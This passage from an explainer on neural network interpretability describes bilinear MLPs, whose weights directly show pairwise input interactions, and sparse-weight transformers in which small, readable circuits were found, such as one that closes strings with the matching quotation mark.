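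A different approach is to build networks that are easier to analyse. Bilinear MLPs replace the usual nonlinearity with the same kind of product that bilinear autoencoders use, so each output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs:

$$y_k = \sum_{i,j} B_{kij}\, x_i x_j$$

The weight $B_{kij}$ directly gives the strength of each pairwise interaction, whatever the input. Pearce and co-authors used these weights in a small language model to trace a feature for phrases like "not good" to interactions between negation and sentiment. The method requires bilinear layers, so it doesn't work on existing models with ordinary layers.

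OpenAI researchers tried a third option in 2025, training small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. On simple Python coding tasks, they found circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. An early MLP layer produces one signal for "this is a quotation mark" and another for "single or double". A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Each step can be read directly from the connections between a few units, without a dictionary. But such models take a lot of compute to train for what they can do, and the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.
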